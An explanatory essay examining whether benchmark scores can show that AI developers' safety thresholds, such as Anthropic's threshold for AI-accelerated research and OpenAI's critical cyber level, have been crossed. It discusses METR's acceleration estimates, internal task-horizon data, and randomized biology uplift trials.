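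## Whether a benchmark result shows that a safety threshold has been crossed

Even if a developer knows months ahead that its next model will solve 90% of a benchmark, it may not know whether to tighten its safeguards. The safety policies that guide this decision mostly refer to effects outside the test, such as the speed of research or the harm a person could do with a model's help. Inferring these effects from a score requires further assumptions about the tasks, the model's users and the causes of progress.

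### How safety policies define thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
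2. The automation of research by AI plausibly explains the increase, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

A capability index helps with the first condition because it gives a rate of progress that can be compared with an earlier rate. But an index covers benchmark tasks, while the condition concerns overall capabilities. Because the condition uses the word "expects", a forecast can also be enough to meet it. No score is direct evidence for or against the second condition, since a model's results do not show why they improved.

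OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have reached that level. Over the following week, the computing hardware assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, although other models took up about 85% of the difference. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra had reached the critical level. A precautionary rule of this kind requires only that nobody can rule the capability out, which is much easier to establish from test results than that the model has the capability.

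### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is relevant to both of Anthropic's conditions. Over eleven weeks, METR staff reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not run their own tests on those models.

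Their main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's web summary of its method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes a version with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To detect acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at a chosen model, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A rise of 15 points a year before the split and 30 points a year after it would give a ratio of 2. METR compared growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

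| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them) |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The index is also least reliable for the newest models. Most of its benchmarks were already below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which made that model's score more uncertain, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

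METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores showed, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the true ratio is 1.9, an 80% share means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

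In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave a much larger number for their own productivity, estimating that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence, but Cotra, who works at METR and had no part in the assessment, argues that it is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from growth in compute and from better methods. If the two contributed equally before and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need compute. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in methods, or nine times. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. The match with the polls depends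 heavily on these assumptions, but the calculation shows why a twelvefold personal speed-up can't be compared directly with a threshold of twofold overall progress.

Readers cannot check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published index is therefore only part of the basis for METR's conclusion, and readers have to trust METR's judgment on the rest.

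### A single jump or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview belonged to a new family of models and scored far above its predecessors. A single jump between families can look like acceleration, which would lead to a very different forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index rises 15 points a year and a new family then adds 12 points at once. The index gains 27 points in the year of the jump, 1.8 times the usual amount, but only 15 the year after. If the yearly rate had instead risen to 27, the first year would look the same, but the index would gain another 27 points in the second.

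METR bases its answer on unreleased models that came after Mythos Preview, whose scores made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a one-time jump with no change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

A combination of a jump and a faster trend is also possible. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos Preview fits well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value, or 1.69 times if the new model takes ten weeks to affect research. Either figure implies that lasting progress is clearly faster than before, but less than twice as fast. dprkay still thinks that METR is right about the current pace, and that the rate for much of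 2026 was closer to 1.5.

Another objection concerns the cause of the speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have received the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. That would satisfy the first condition of the threshold but not the second. It would also help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, some of whom had already sped up. METR attributes the speedup to AI partly on the basis of redacted evidence, so outsiders cannot settle this point.

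### Meeting the threshold on expected progress

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

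Whether a developer has met its threshold depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is far smaller than the measurement error. If we treat the interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 as a probability distribution for the true ratio, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 is roughly 40%. More precise scores would narrow the interval but would not settle which models to include or where to split the trend.

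On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are consistent because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's future research. Counting expected progress gives a developer time to prepare, which matters because the largest errors in earlier forecasts that gave dates were underestimates. However, it also requires outsiders to evaluate a forecast whose main inputs are confidential.

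Test results had more influence earlier in the year, when they suggested that the threshold had not been crossed. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, citing its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Failure on tasks that the feared capability requires is good evidence that a model lacks it, but success is harder to interpret because the test may omit other requirements.

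### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) challenges the assumption that models with long time horizons on benchmarks can complete long tasks in real research. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch index into METR time horizons at 80% success and compared them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

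The larger ratios compare the frontier estimate with internal figures for different models. The frontier estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success is also extrapolated from a converted score, not measured. It lies well beyond the tested range, since METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on its January suite. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer comparisons, but the companies and METR still measure different things.

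Part of the 33-fold gap may come from whose working time each measure counts. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and in its earlier experiment they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI's September report describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If those estimates refer to a researcher who knows the code, adjusting for this difference alone would reduce the gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

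OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether each request succeeded, and estimated the human times instead of recording them. Errors in these times lower the 80% horizon, as they do on METR's suite, but human help raises it. METR's agents work alone, whereas more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report needed at least one intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have shortened OpenAI's horizon and widened Naam's gap.

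Naam lists, among the replies to the essay, the objection that some requests may be impossible for anyone. Such requests can greatly shorten a model's horizon at 80% success. The model in the earlier example has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and about 2.4 hours at 80%. If 15% of real requests cannot be done, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to about 30 minutes. If 20% cannot be done, it would have to succeed on all the others, so it has no 80% horizon. Nobody has published the share of impossible requests in the companies' data, so it is unclear how much of the gap they explain.

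Success rates on longer tasks look better than an 80% horizon of 12 minutes suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November follow-up, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That would put the 50% horizon at around two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's original tasks. Results also varied widely by type of task. Agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

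OpenAI's own descriptions of its progress seem to differ widely. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement gives no success rate, so it does not contradict a 12-minute time horizon at an 80% success rate.

Success rates may have risen slowly since June partly because researchers are giving better models harder work. OpenAI reports that its researchers now hand over longer and higher-level tasks more often. Sorting tasks by estimated time controls for length but not for other kinds of difficulty, so it would not fully remove this effect. Running a fixed set of old requests on each new model would test this explanation.

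Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how reliably agents do real research, but not that they overstate it by a factor of 33 or more. The argument is weaker against Anthropic's threshold, which does not require agents to work unaided, because a tool that often fails can still speed up a researcher who checks and corrects its work. Naam also acknowledges that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies and criticises it for not publishing comparable data.

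### Automatic tests and usable work

Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work comes from how benchmarks are scored. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks from a randomized trial. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. A test checks the behaviour its author thought of, while a reviewer can also reject code that is badly documented or hard to maintain.

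Training may widen this gap. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where a computer cannot check the answer. Models could therefore improve faster on automatically scored tasks than on the work a threshold concerns. The judgment tasks of Kinniment and colleagues cover some of the work that automatic scoring misses, but the 2025 result comes from a much weaker agent than today's and does not show how large the gap is now.

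A model with a low pass rate in review may still be useful. If a reviewer rejects code that needs ten minutes of repair but would take three hours to write from scratch, the model has still saved most of the work. Measuring that saving requires people to do the task with the model.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of that kind. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it unlikely that better researchers chose the better model. But the pilot covers one task with a clear numerical goal, and it compares two models rather than work with and without AI. It also measures only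 one step in research, so the result does not mean that the company's progress was 1.8 times as fast.

### Biology: test questions and laboratory work

Biological risk raises the same problem with higher stakes. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published that November, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden advance beforehand.

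A graded set of biology questions measures whether a model can answer clear questions correctly. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, may not notice when a step has gone wrong, and has to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory, using a randomized trial with 153 participants. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

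The trial is much closer to the lower threshold than a question test, because it measures what people can do with a model's help. But a result that is not significant does not rule out a real effect. Suppose the novices were split evenly and a hypothetical 5% would finish the tasks without AI. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised that share to about 20%. If AI doubled it to 10%, the trial would detect the difference only about one time in five, even though doubling the number of capable people could matter a great deal for safety.

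The trial is also limited by its participants and its date. It tested novices, who are the wrong group for a threshold about novel weapons, because the concern there is more likely to be trained scientists who lack one piece of expertise. It also used models that were more than a year old when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2. Researchers can repeat question tests for every release, but a laboratory trial takes far longer, and developers may have replaced the models it tested by the time it ends. If researchers ran trials with several generations of models, they could check whether gains on the questions predict gains in the laboratory. A single trial cannot establish that relation, so a high score on biology questions is a reason for precautions and further testing, but it does not measure how many more people could make a weapon.
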